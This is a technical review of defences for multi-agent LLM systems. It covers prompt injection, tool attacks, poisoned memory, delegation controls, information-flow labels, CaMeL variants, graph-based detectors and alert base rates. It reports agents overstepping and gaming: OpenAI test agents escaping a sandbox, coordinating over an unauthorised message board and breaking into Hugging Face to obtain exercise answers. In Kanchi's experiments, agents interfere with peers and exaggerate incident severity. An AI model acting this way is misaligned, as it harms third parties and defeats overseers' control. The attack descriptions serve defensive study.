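where m is the median error in harmless runs and MAD is the median distance from m. Shi and colleagues set k to 3. A lower value catches more attacks but blocks more harmless messages.

The tests used teams of eight agents in four layouts, usually with GPT-4o-mini. The table compares SAIGuard with XG-Guard, the best of six earlier defences that identify a harmful agent from its output and then isolate it.

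| Attack | No defence | XG-Guard | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 19.3% | 9.1% | 8.5% |
| Attack through tools | 54.1% | 17.5% | 9.6% |
| Poisoned memory | 51.2% | 39.0% | 3.4% |
| Altered messages between agents | 14.0% | 0.5% | 0% |

Average accuracy on the agents' tasks was also higher with SAIGuard, at 90%, versus 80% for XG-Guard and 64% with no defence. Shi and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to keeping agents connected, since isolating an agent can cut off information the others need.

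SAIGuard's advantage is largest for poisoned memory and negligible for prompt injection. The comparison doesn't show how much of this advantage comes from acting earlier, because the two systems also detect attacks differently. Predicting the spread seems to matter less than the design suggests. In a test on poisoned memory, removing the prediction step lowered the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, only from 98.7% to 96.0%. Much of the benefit may come from recognising unusual messages and stopping them before delivery.

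Shi and colleagues didn't test SAIGuard against attackers who adapt to it. Such attackers could search for messages that keep the error below the limit, much as Nasr and colleagues searched for text that would get past other filters. A system that learns what is normal may also flag harmless changes, such as the kitchen company's first order from a new supplier.

### What a lower success rate is worth

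The main objection to these defences is that they are probabilistic. If a defence fails once in a thousand attempts and nothing limits the number of attempts, an attacker who keeps trying can expect to get through. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, a view David C shares.

The usual argument for training and filters is that a lower success rate forces attackers to make more attempts. At a success rate of 17.8% per attempt, an attacker needs about six attempts on average, and at 0.43% about 230. That many strange invoices might well attract attention. A company can also switch to a better model or add a filter without redesigning its system, which matters if a redesign would take months. Even Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, as one part of a broader defence.

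This reply is convincing when attempts are visible or expensive and the damage is limited, but much weaker when the attacker can practise in private. One search for effective wording in *Share-Borne AI Virus* cost roughly $200, but even that would be a small investment if success pays £4,800. The kitchen company should use a well-trained model and filter its messages, but it shouldn't rely on either to protect the bank account. If the bank only allows payments to accounts that finance has registered by hand, sending more emails doesn't improve the stranger's chance of redirecting a payment to an unregistered account.

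## Can access control and data-flow rules stop movement between domains?

The bank's own software enforces the list of registered accounts, so the list protects the money even when an agent is fooled. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) proposes as a general standard that an agent should be unable to exceed the authority someone explicitly gave it, even if an attacker controls everything the agent writes.

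Four kinds of control are meant to meet this standard. The table shows what each would do about the kitchen company's two thefts: the emailed demand for £4,800 and the false account number in the shared memory.

| Control | The £4,800 demand | The false account number |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated identity | Not stopped: the order really came from the orchestrator | Not stopped: the note really came from the mail agent |
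| Least privilege | Not stopped if the orchestrator can start a payment task itself | Stopped if the mail agent can't write supplier details |
| Delegation that can only narrow | Stopped: the office manager granted only reading | Not stopped if the permission to pay names a supplier but no account |
| Information-flow control | Stopped: the order depends on a stranger's email | Stopped: the number is still marked as untrusted in the notes |

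### Identity and least privilege

The software around an agent can hold a secret key and sign the agent's messages with it, so that recipients can check who sent them. This prevents an outsider from impersonating the orchestrator. The orchestrator's own messages can still be unsafe, because the software will also sign an order based on a stranger's email. Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which decides whether they may do what they are asking to do.

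Identity also helps protect credentials. An ordinary access token works for anyone who holds it, but developers can bind a token to one agent's key so that a stolen copy doesn't work without that key. Binding might have blocked the AgentCore attack, in which the attacker used credentials taken from a public agent. But binding only helps if the key stays protected. In Dantuluri and Sundi's tests, a stolen token still worked when the attacker could also present the victim's identity.

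Least privilege limits what an attacker gains by fooling an agent. The kitchen company could let the mail agent save summaries but not supplier details, which would close the route through the shared memory. An employee would then have to enter the new account number whenever a supplier changed banks.

The permissions an agent needs also vary from task to task. The payments agent needs access to the bank account when an invoice is due, but not when the office manager wants a summary. A permanent permission gives it access in both cases, so several recent designs grant permissions for each task instead.

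### Delegation that can only narrow

Suppose the office manager's request carries a list of permitted actions, S₀. Each time an agent delegates part of the job, the software calculates the next agent's scope as

Sᵢ₊₁ = Sᵢ ∩ Gᵢ₊₁,

where Sᵢ is the parent's scope and Gᵢ₊₁ is the grant to the child. The child's scope therefore lies within both its own grant and its parent's scope. The same holds at every handoff, so no agent in the chain can do anything outside S₀. For the summary, S₀ contains only "read today's invoices". The orchestrator can try to grant "pay £4,800", but the intersection is empty, and the software in front of the bank refuses the payment.

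*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, this kind of delegation can't increase authority. The token must list the actual permissions, not just a name such as "payments", and the software at each tool must be able to check them.

In *AGENTCAP* (2026), each delegating agent signs the token it issues. When an agent uses a token, the software traces the chain of delegation back to the original grant. At each step it checks the signature, that the token grants no more than the one before it, and that nobody has revoked the permission. The software repeats these checks every time a token is used, so revoking the orchestrator's permission also disables every agent below it. *DelegateGuard* (2026) adds that revocation must reach queued tasks, or an agent may start a task after someone has cancelled the request behind it.

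These checks are fast. *Access Control for Agentic AI* reports that cA2A, which adds them to the A2A protocol, takes about 0.22 milliseconds per handoff. Its developers tested it on 5,400 generated chains.

Narrowing permissions at each delegation doesn't by itself protect resources that agents can use up. If the orchestrator has a £5,000 spending limit and passes the same limit to two agents, neither agent's limit exceeds the orchestrator's, but together they can spend £10,000. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) argues that the system therefore needs a running balance as well as narrow permissions.

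### What current frameworks lack

Most developers would have to add these controls themselves. Dantuluri and Sundi set eight requirements, including narrowing, tokens bound to their holder, revocation, an audit trail and enforcement outside the model. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three popular frameworks for building agents, meet none of them by default. Dantuluri and Sundi ran attacks only on LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two.

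MCP does better, according to their reading of its July 2026 specification. It supports short-lived tokens and limits each token to one server, but doesn't narrow permissions as they pass from one agent to another. Their two tables differ on whether MCP partly covers key rotation, revocation and auditing, but both list narrowing as missing. MCP's authorisation is built on OAuth, which has the same gap. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that an OAuth token can record who acted for whom without reducing what each may do.

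Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker, a program that sits between agents and tools and checks every call. It accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens and took about 2.6 microseconds per decision. A compromised agent could reach 1.5 actions on average, compared with 8,100 when every agent held the same broad credential.

That comparison is less impressive than it looks because 8,100 is the total number of actions in the simulation and 1.5 is the average size of the tasks the researchers assigned. The test shows that the broker enforces narrow permissions, but it doesn't show that a company could write permissions that narrow. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

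### A fooled reviewer and an independent check

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested whether a check outside the models can contain an agent whose judgement has failed. In their pipeline, a researcher agent gathers information, a validator approves or rejects the task, and an executor can change a database of email records. They ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, three times each.

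One attack replaced the validator with a routine that forges approvals. The executor then carried out every unsafe action when there was no independent check and none when there was one, although the validator was compromised in both cases.

The check combined a signed single-use token tied to the task with a policy listing which data each action may access. Safin and colleagues tested each part separately against an attacker who had stolen the signing key. The policy stopped every attack without the token, which stopped none on its own. The token should still prevent forgery by an attacker without the key, but they didn't measure this.

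The score was perfect partly because the main policy copied the labels that defined which tasks were unsafe. A second policy, written by hand without the labels, did equally well. But the same team wrote both that policy and the tasks, and real tasks are likely to be harder to classify.

The check also did not help when the validator wrongly rejected legitimate tasks. When a retrieved document contained a fake approval, the pipeline blocked 49% of the safe tasks because the validator treated the claim as suspicious. Adding a model that removed such claims before the validator read them cut this to 7%.

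### Labels that follow the data

Narrowing delegation limits what an agent may do but doesn't track where its information came from. Information-flow control tracks this by labelling data and carrying the labels along as agents use it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and the confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data.

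When an agent mixes data, the labels combine:

- The result is untrusted if any of the inputs is untrusted.
- The only people who may read the result are those who may read all of the inputs.

Suppose a trusted price list is readable by the office manager and the finance team, and an untrusted email is readable by the office manager and the stranger who sent it. A note that draws on both is untrusted, and only the office manager may read it.

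FIDES can't determine which inputs affected a model's answer, so it treats all of them as having affected it and gives the answer the combined label of the whole conversation so far.

Before each tool call, the software can check two rules. The first allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to act and the details of the action are both trusted. The second allows information to be sent only if every recipient has permission to read it.

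The first rule stops both of the kitchen company's thefts. The £4,800 order is untrusted because the orchestrator read a summary of a stranger's email before writing it. In the other theft, the decision to pay is legitimate, but the account number in the notes is untrusted. The rule works only if the labels travel with messages and stay attached in shared memory. FIDES handles one agent, and *SafeFlow* (2026) extends the idea to several agents by tracing data through their messages and tool results.

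If an agent read every email directly, its whole conversation would become untrusted and it could no longer take consequential actions. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables. The planning model receives only a variable's name and can tell a tool to use the contents without reading them. If it needs a fact from the contents, it can query a separate model that has no tools, and can limit the answer to yes or no. A company might let such an answer influence a payment, because a yes-or-no answer leaves little room for a malicious instruction.

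### What FIDES protects and what it costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in simulated everyday tasks. Without rules, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent running GPT-4o. With the rules on, none succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES, after the researchers excluded cases they considered misjudged or harmless.

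The table shows the share of tasks that the agents completed when nobody was attacking them.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |
| Average | 84% | 42% | 50% |

In the paper's headline result, FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent that is also subject to the rules. Its completion rate is about 34 percentage points lower than that of an agent without rules. Some of the failures came from GPT-4o, an old model, confusing the variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent with rules grew to 16 points.

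A better model can't recover every lost task, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules forbid. Paying an emailed invoice is similar, so the kitchen company would need an exception or an employee's approval for part of its normal work.

The guarantee does not stop a hostile email from making a summary false, as long as the email doesn't trigger a forbidden action. FIDES blocks direct flows of secret data, but an observer may still learn something about that data from the agent's choices. If the research agent orders from a cheaper supplier only when the bank balance is low, an order from that supplier reveals that the balance is low.

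### CaMeL and the gap between agents

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, fixes the plan before any untrusted data arrives. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program listing the tools to call. Another model, which has no tools, processes emails and web pages. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks security rules before each tool call. Hostile text can change a value or determine which planned branch the program takes, but it can't add a new step.

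An attacker can succeed by changing a value without changing the agent's plan. Ji and colleagues asked a CaMeL agent to let the homeowner's daughter in, using the ID from a recent message. An attacker's text in the message substituted a different ID, and the agent carried out the plan for the wrong person. The false account number would work the same way unless a rule required account numbers to come from a trusted source.

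In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found another weakness that appears when several CaMeL agents work together. In their example, a user asks the system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A database agent retrieves the records, which contain a hidden instruction to email them to an outsider. The orchestrator handles the records as data but includes the summary in its message to a notification agent. That agent treats the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model reads the hidden instruction. It then adds the email to its plan, and the records leak even though every agent followed CaMeL's method.

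Under mild assumptions, Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that any hierarchy of two or more such agents has this weakness if one of its tools returns untrusted data. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter blocks anything from a tool from entering the instruction, and the receiving agent's planning model has no access to the contents of the variables.

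They tested each arrangement with 949 attacks per model, in a multi-agent version of AgentDojo.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The difference between the last two columns comes from about nine attacks, all of which exploited the gap between agents. Ordinary CaMeL so stopped nearly everything in this benchmark, though an attacker who deliberately targeted the gap would probably succeed more often. The proof and the worked example support multi-CaMeL more strongly than the benchmark does.

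Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the effect on task completion in a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks. Putting CaMeL in each agent reduced completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures happened because the program was fixed too early and the agent later needed an unplanned step.

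Multi-CaMeL covers only hierarchies in which each agent has one parent. It doesn't yet cover shared memory, so the kitchen company would still need another control for that. The interpreter can also miss some indirect dependencies, such as when an untrusted condition determines a value that keeps its trusted label.

### Rules for the whole system

ControlValve, by Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2025), restricts which agents may call one another. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes its two stages. Before any untrusted data arrives, a model creates a graph of permitted calls and writes a plain-language rule for each. During the task, software rejects any call outside the graph, and another model judges whether each remaining call follows its rule.

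For the invoice summary, the graph would have no link to the payments agent, so the £4,800 theft would fail however persuasive the email was. A genuine payment task would need that link, and the system would then depend on a model to notice the false account number. If the planning model writes too loose a rule, the gap lasts for the whole task. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) adds that the graph needs revising when an agent joins or the plan changes, and that ControlValve checks calls but not influence through memory.

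SEAgent (Ji et al., January 2026) records information flows as a graph and checks them against written rules. People label each agent, tool and database in advance, with help from a model. One rule blocks any path from an unverified agent to a tool with sensitivity above "low", even if the path passes through other agents. In the paper's earlier example, this rule would keep the front door locked because the search agent came from a third party.

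In single-agent tests, SEAgent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39% to 0%, and wrongly blocked only two tasks in a separate test of ordinary work. The evidence that it protects systems with several agents is one worked example. Ji and colleagues also ran SEAgent on a multi-agent benchmark, but without labels or rules, so those results measure speed and task completion, not security.

SEAgent allows any action that no rule matches, so an attack that nobody anticipated gets through. It also starts a new graph for each request and gives each database a single fixed label. If the kitchen company labeled its shared notes as trusted, the false account number would pass, but labeling them as unverified would stop the payments agent from using them to pay anyone.

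### Liu and colleagues' zero-trust design

Liu and colleagues propose combining several controls. An identity module gives every model a key and short-lived credentials. A gateway carries all messages between models and blocks any that the policy doesn't allow. Output checks examine what a model produces before anything acts on it, and an auditing module logs activity and looks for unusual behaviour.

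The design is a proposal in a survey, and the evidence for it comes from experiments on separate parts, which do not show how well the parts work together. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker resembles the identity module and the gateway, and Safin and colleagues tested an independent policy. Output checks that depend on a model can fail in the same ways as the message filters that Nasr and colleagues defeated.

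Liu and colleagues weaken the design by having large models in the cloud set and enforce the policy, because an attacker may be able to fool those models too. They cite a test in which GPT-4.1 judged only 27% of complex permission questions correctly. Dantuluri and Sundi, by contrast, treat enforcement outside the model as their most important requirement. The survey also encrypts messages with the sender's public key, which needs correcting because the recipient couldn't read them.

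Liu and colleagues acknowledge that zero trust is complex and expensive to run, and that introducing only parts of it can leave serious gaps. They also accept that perimeter defence also uses access control and cryptographic identity. The two approaches therefore differ mainly in where and how often the system applies these checks.

### Someone has to write the rules

All of these systems enforce rules that a person or model must first write. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, argues that large organisations can't tailor permissions to every task, because assignments may change hourly while access policies change slowly. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker can issue a narrower token in about five microseconds, but a person or model must still decide what the token should allow.

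The kitchen company could manage this for payments. It has few suppliers, they rarely change banks, and a mistake is expensive, so finance can approve each account. Doing the same for an open-ended request such as "find out why this order is late" is much harder, because nobody knows in advance which records or people the agents will need.

### Flows that avoid the check

A gateway can inspect only what passes through it. The OpenAI agents that METR investigated shared a message board that nobody had authorised, and rules on the permitted channels wouldn't have covered it. Agents that share a computer may also be able to exchange information through its files.

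An attacker can get information past the check in pieces that are harmless on their own, for example by working out a bank balance from a series of yes-or-no answers. Surapani and colleagues consider limiting how much information builds up this way one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

### Labels that spread too far

Untrusted labels can also spread until they block useful work. If the orchestrator reads one email from a stranger, everything it writes afterwards is labelled untrusted, and so is the work of every agent that reads its messages. A few days later, most of the shared memory might be labelled untrusted too, and the payments agent would have to refuse genuine invoices.

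*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) criticises FIDES for treating the existence of a path as strong evidence that information travelled along it. A model may read an email and then write something unrelated to it. A more precise method would block less legitimate work, but if it wrongly removed a label, an attack could get through.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that labels spread less when work is divided among more agents, because each agent sees less of the data. But the number of links to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents. *APPA* (2026) instead opens a temporary branch of an agent to read untrusted material, and returns only a short, fixed-format answer to the main conversation.

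A company can also remove a label deliberately. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that a signature from a known source could justify a less restrictive label. A supplier's signed invoice might then count as trusted, although an attacker who had broken into the supplier's systems could also sign invoices.

### Harm within the permitted scope

An agent can do damage without exceeding its permissions. *AIP* (2026) describes a protocol for delegation between agents that prevents an agent from widening its scope but does not protect against misuse of a permitted tool. If the kitchen company lets its agents take amounts from invoices, a registered supplier could send an inflated invoice and be overpaid, even though the money would go to the correct account.

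Kanchi studied a version of this problem without an attacker. Two agents each had to resolve a security incident before a deadline, and they competed for the same queue slot. The software let each agent change the other's incident, but each agent's written instructions assigned it only its own. In two sets of 40 runs without enforcement, one agent's behaviour led to avoidable missed deadlines for the other in 15 runs of the first set and 14 of the second.

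Kanchi tested two defences, a fixed check against the written assignments and a model that judged each action beforehand. Both blocked every attempt to change the other agent's incident, and avoidable missed deadlines fell to at most one in 40. An agent could still exaggerate the severity of its own incident to move ahead in the queue. Neither defence detected this, because the agent had changed only its own record. The low number of missed deadlines suggests this did little damage here, but an agent with a stronger incentive might do this more.

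The way the software presented options also affected whether agents interfered with each other. In another experiment, no agent interfered with its peer when the list of suggested actions omitted that option, even though the tool was still available. Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 runs in which the list included the option, the agents were competing, and the software stated the payoff. Two newer Claude models never did so in 100 runs. Leaving harmful options off the list might therefore prevent some misuse with little effort, but this depends on the model's behavior and would not work if an attacker controlled the model.

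Kanchi recommends basing authorisation on an action's likely effects as well as the record it changes. For the incident queue, the software would have to judge whether a severity rating was honest, which is much harder than checking whose incident it was.

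## How well can a breach be detected once it has begun?

Some attacks will get past every control described so far. An inflated invoice from a registered supplier breaks no access rule, and a plausible email can pass a message filter. The company has to notice such attacks from the way its agents behave. Published detectors considerably limit the spread of attacks in laboratory tests, but attacks are much rarer in ordinary traffic, so most alerts there are likely to be false. Even a correct alert may not stop an attack. Before the July intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI's monitoring tools had raised alerts about its agents, but the people who investigated let the tests continue.

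### What a detector can see

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes two ways to detect intruders on an ordinary network. Signature detection looks for behaviour defined in advance as undesirable, so it tends to miss new attacks. Anomaly detection flags whatever is unusual for a particular user or machine. It can catch new attacks, but an attacker may be able to gradually train the system to treat the attack as normal.

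Either method can use only what the detector sees. The table shows what a detector would see from different views of the theft of £4,800 from the kitchen company, in which the mail agent passed on a stranger's demand and the orchestrator ordered the payment.

| View | Possible clue to the theft | What this view misses |
|---|---|---|
| One message | Odd wording in the stranger's email | Requests that look routine, and fragments that are harmful only in combination |
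| One agent's history | The mail agent rarely reports urgent demands for payment | Agents that behave normally on bad input, such as the payments agent |
| Communication graph (who wrote what to whom) | The payment order closely follows a message from the mail agent | Influence through shared memory or channels nobody authorised |
| Full trace | The office manager asked for a summary, but the job ended in a payment | Anything that only another company's logs record |

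A full trace is an ordered record of every message, memory access and tool call in a job, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. It is the only view here that includes the office manager's original request, so only the trace shows that the payment was unrelated to it. But traces are long, expensive to analyse and full of sensitive data, and even a complete one may not show which piece of text caused an action.

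### Scoring agents on a graph

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, built a detector that uses the communication graph. The agents work in rounds of dialogue, and the detector runs at the end of each round:

1. It turns everything each agent has written so far into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Each agent is a node in the graph.
2. It does the same for the messages that one agent has sent another, and merges them into one list for that link. Each link is an edge.
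3. A graph neural network updates each agent's list using the lists of the agents that write to it and the messages they sent. An agent's score can therefore depend on its neighbours as well as its own words.
4. A classifier converts each agent's final list into a probability that an attacker has compromised it.
5. The software cuts the outgoing links of every agent it considers compromised. If Eₜ is the set of links in round t and Fₜ the set of flagged agents, the next round uses

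Eₜ₊₁ = Eₜ \ {(i, j) : i ∈ Fₜ}.

A flagged agent can still receive messages but can't send any. If the kitchen company's detector flagged the mail agent, the orchestrator would stop getting the mail agent's summaries. If the detector wrongly flagged the orchestrator, all delegation would stop, because every task in a star topology comes from the orchestrator.

SAIGuard, the filter described earlier, also represents agents as a graph, but it checks each message before delivery. G-Safeguard runs after the round ends, when the recipients have already read any malicious messages.

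Wang and colleagues trained the detector on simulated conversations in which they knew which agents were hostile. They generated layouts with between a fifth and all of the possible links between agents, and also reported results for chains and stars. In one kind of attack, hostile agents gave other agents false information about a test question. In the other kinds, the attacker exploited an agent's tools or planted false records in its memory. The table shows the share of agents in a chain running GPT-4o-mini that gave wrong or malicious output.

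| Attack | At the start | After three rounds, no defence | After three rounds, G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| False information, common-sense questions | 29.1% | 45.9% | 27.5% |
| False information, general knowledge | 19.6% | 34.5% | 22.0% |
| False information, mathematics | 11.3% | 15.2% | 9.6% |
| Attack through tools | 3.1% | 36.5% | 3.0% |
| Poisoned memory | 8.8% | 18.1% | 10.0% |

With G-Safeguard, the share of agents affected after three rounds was close to the starting share, so the detector mostly stopped the attack from spreading but did little to undo it. It worked less well with some other models. With Llama-3.1-70B, tool attacks affected 50% of agents at the start. After three rounds, they affected 61% with the detector and 70% without it.

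G-Safeguard's effect also varied with the layout. On the general-knowledge questions, it lowered the rate by 13 to 33 percentage points in chains and by 10 to 39 in stars, depending on the model. Across the tests, the average reduction was about 22 points for false information on general-knowledge questions, 16 for poisoned memory and 13 for tool attacks.

### Attackers and the agents they convert

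Cutting off the original attacker can come too late if other agents already believe its claims and are repeating them. In *INFA-GUARD*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared defending a system against the attackers alone with defending it against both the attackers and the agents they had infected. When the infected agents remained, the attack success rate after three rounds was 11% higher for poisoned memory and 30% higher for tool attacks.

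The INFA-Guard detector therefore gives each agent two scores, one for being an attacker and one for being infected. The infection score is based on the agent's latest output, how it differs from the previous one, and the average of all its outputs so far. An agent that suddenly changes its answer is more suspicious than one that has always disagreed.

INFA-Guard also uses the layout to correct its scores. Zhou and colleagues prove that an infected agent must have at least one hostile or infected neighbour, because it must have caught the infection from one. If the detector flags an agent as infected but all its neighbours seem clean, it either withdraws the flag or rates the neighbours as more likely to be hostile or infected. INFA-Guard then replaces attackers with copies of a trusted agent and has a language model clean the infected agents' replies, which keeps the links between agents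 intact.

The proof assumes that infections spread only along the graph's links. At the kitchen company, the false account number reached the payments agent through the shared memory. The agent's only neighbour in the graph, the orchestrator, might have been clean. In that case, INFA-Guard could reject a correct detection or wrongly flag the orchestrator as infected. Adding the shared memory to the graph as a node might fix this, but Zhou and colleagues' design has nodes only for agents.

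They tested chains, trees, stars and random layouts. The table gives results for the random layouts after three rounds, again as the share of agents behaving wrongly or maliciously.

| Attack | Model | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False information, common-sense questions | GPT-4o-mini | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
| False information, common-sense questions | Qwen3-235B | 79.3% | 26.3% | 13.4% |
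| Attack through tools | GPT-4o-mini | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| Attack through tools | Qwen3-235B | 14.3% | 7.3% | 3.7% |
| Poisoned memory | GPT-4o-mini | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% |
| Poisoned memory | Qwen3-235B | 44.0% | 13.3% | 8.7% |

INFA-Guard did better than G-Safeguard in all of these cases and tied with it on mathematics questions. With Qwen3-235B, tool attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time against a rival defence, AgentSafe, and 3.7% of the time against INFA-Guard. This contradicts the paper's claim that INFA-Guard had the lowest attack success rate in every scenario. But AgentSafe did very badly against false information, so INFA-Guard is still the better general defence.

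INFA-Guard also worked in larger systems without retraining. With 50 agents, the rate rose from 13.3% to 17.3% over three rounds without a defence, and fell from 10.2% to 9.2% with INFA-Guard. The detector added less than 10% to the text that the models read and wrote.

The attacks reported in both papers come from existing datasets and don't adapt to the detector. An attacker who could test messages against a copy of the detector might do much better, as Nasr and colleagues found with message filters. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that INFA-Guard needs labelled training data and at least one round of dialogue before it can identify a threat. A one-round delay does little harm when agents are debating a test question, but an agent with a bank credential could make a payment in the first round.

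### Ten malicious messages in a million

In the experiments above, every team contains an attacker or a poisoned agent. A company's agents may work for weeks without encountering one, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alerts than real ones.

Suppose a large company's agents exchange a million messages a day, and ten of them are malicious. A detector catches 95% of the malicious messages and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises about 10,000 alerts a day, of which nine or ten are real. In general, the chance that an alert is real is

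P(malicious | alert) = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f),

where p is the share of messages that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. Here the result is about 0.1%. If checking an alert takes two minutes, the company needs about 42 people working eight-hour days to check them all.

A higher detection rate hardly helps, because even a detector that caught all ten messages would produce the same 10,000 false alerts. For half the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from one in a hundred to about one in 100,000. Such a low rate is also hard to confirm, because showing it with 95% confidence would require testing about 300,000 harmless messages without a single false alert.

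Axelsson made this argument about ordinary computer networks, using a hypothetical office that produces a million log records and suffers two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. With a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 and perfect detection, two-thirds of alerts are real. If the detection rate drops to 70%, that share falls only to 58%. Axelsson concludes that the false-positive rate is the limiting factor in such a system.

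People's reactions to false alarms make this worse. Axelsson cites studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. These suggest that most people would stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings were false. They might then ignore the real warnings too, even if they had time to check them.

The figure of ten in a million is an assumption, and the true rate depends on what the agents read. If one message in a thousand were malicious, about 9% of the same detector's alerts would be real. If one in a hundred were, about 49% would be real. Alerts from an agent that reads email from strangers may therefore be much more useful than alerts from one that only talks to colleagues, so a company could reasonably monitor the first agent more closely.

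### Combining signals

A detector that makes fewer judgements raises fewer false alerts. If the million messages belong to 50,000 jobs of 20 messages each, a detector that judges whole jobs with the same error rates raises about 500 false alerts instead of 10,000. If each malicious message belongs to a different job, around 2% of its alerts are then real. Axelsson's example similarly groups ten log records into one event.

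Another way is to require several signals before raising an alert. For example, the company might investigate only when a message looks suspicious and the agent that received it then does something unusual. The table assumes each signal has the same error rates as the original detector.

| Rule | False alerts a day | Real alerts a day | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 10,000 | 9.5 | 0.1% |
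| Two independent signals | 100 | 9.0 | 8% |
| Three independent signals | 1 | 8.6 | 90% |
| Two signals, with the second repeating a tenth of the first's false alarms | 1,000 | 9.0 | 0.9% |

Three independent signals reduce the alerts to a manageable number but miss 14% of attacks instead of 5%. The benefit shrinks quickly when the signals are wrong in the same cases, as the last row shows. For example, the kitchen company's first order from a new supplier might involve an unfamiliar sender, an unusual message and a new account number, all for the same innocent reason.

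Correlating signals helps most against an intruder who takes many actions, because each action gives defenders another chance to notice the intrusion. An attack in which a single email leads to a single payment leaves few traces to compare.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on cybersecurity exercises, with some of its usual safeguards turned off to measure the models' full abilities. Agents running on these models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the exercises. The incident left an unusually detailed record of how quickly people noticed and responded. It provides little evidence about how well a detector would recognise a malicious message between agents, because the agents attacked ordinary infrastructure rather than corrupting another model.

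The table combines the timings in OpenAI's technical report with those in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the victim's account. All times are UTC.

| Date | Signal or response | How far the agents had got |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet | Using a shared internal software service in unintended ways |
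| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; OpenAI's responders decide not to stop the test | Administrator access to that service |
| 5 July | A second alert; OpenAI takes the service offline and rebuilds it | Running their own commands on it |
| 11 July, 04:38 | No effective response yet | First internal Hugging Face data exposed |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Hugging Face's tools produce signals during the intrusion, but nobody gives them high priority | First command run on a Hugging Face server |
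| 12 July | | Administrator access across several groups of servers |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Hugging Face has cut the agents' network access | Last recorded action |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring raises another alert | Breaking into OpenAI's own research systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts to stop the tests | Control of an internal server, after reading 956 stored secrets |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face breach | |

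The first clear opportunity came two weeks before the breach. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders correctly traced the alert to the test and found that the agents were using the software service to exchange messages, but judged that the test could continue. A lower false-alarm rate would not have helped, because the responders knew the alert was real but underestimated how serious it was. After the second alert, on 5 July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand its importance, and the tests resumed two days later.

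At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on one server to administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours, over a weekend. According to noze, several security tools produced signals, but nobody raised their priority or put them together while the attack was under way. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* lists ignoring alerts among Hugging Face's mistakes. Kaspersky sells security products, but Hugging Face's own changes point to a similar problem. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a serious signal now pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

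Detection came too late to protect what the agents wanted. They spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained the exercise solutions they were looking for and copied private data, credentials and four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its customers use, but this may be more because the agents were after answers than because the company responded quickly. The company did contain the intrusion before OpenAI contacted it, according to the SANS Institute, and rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure.

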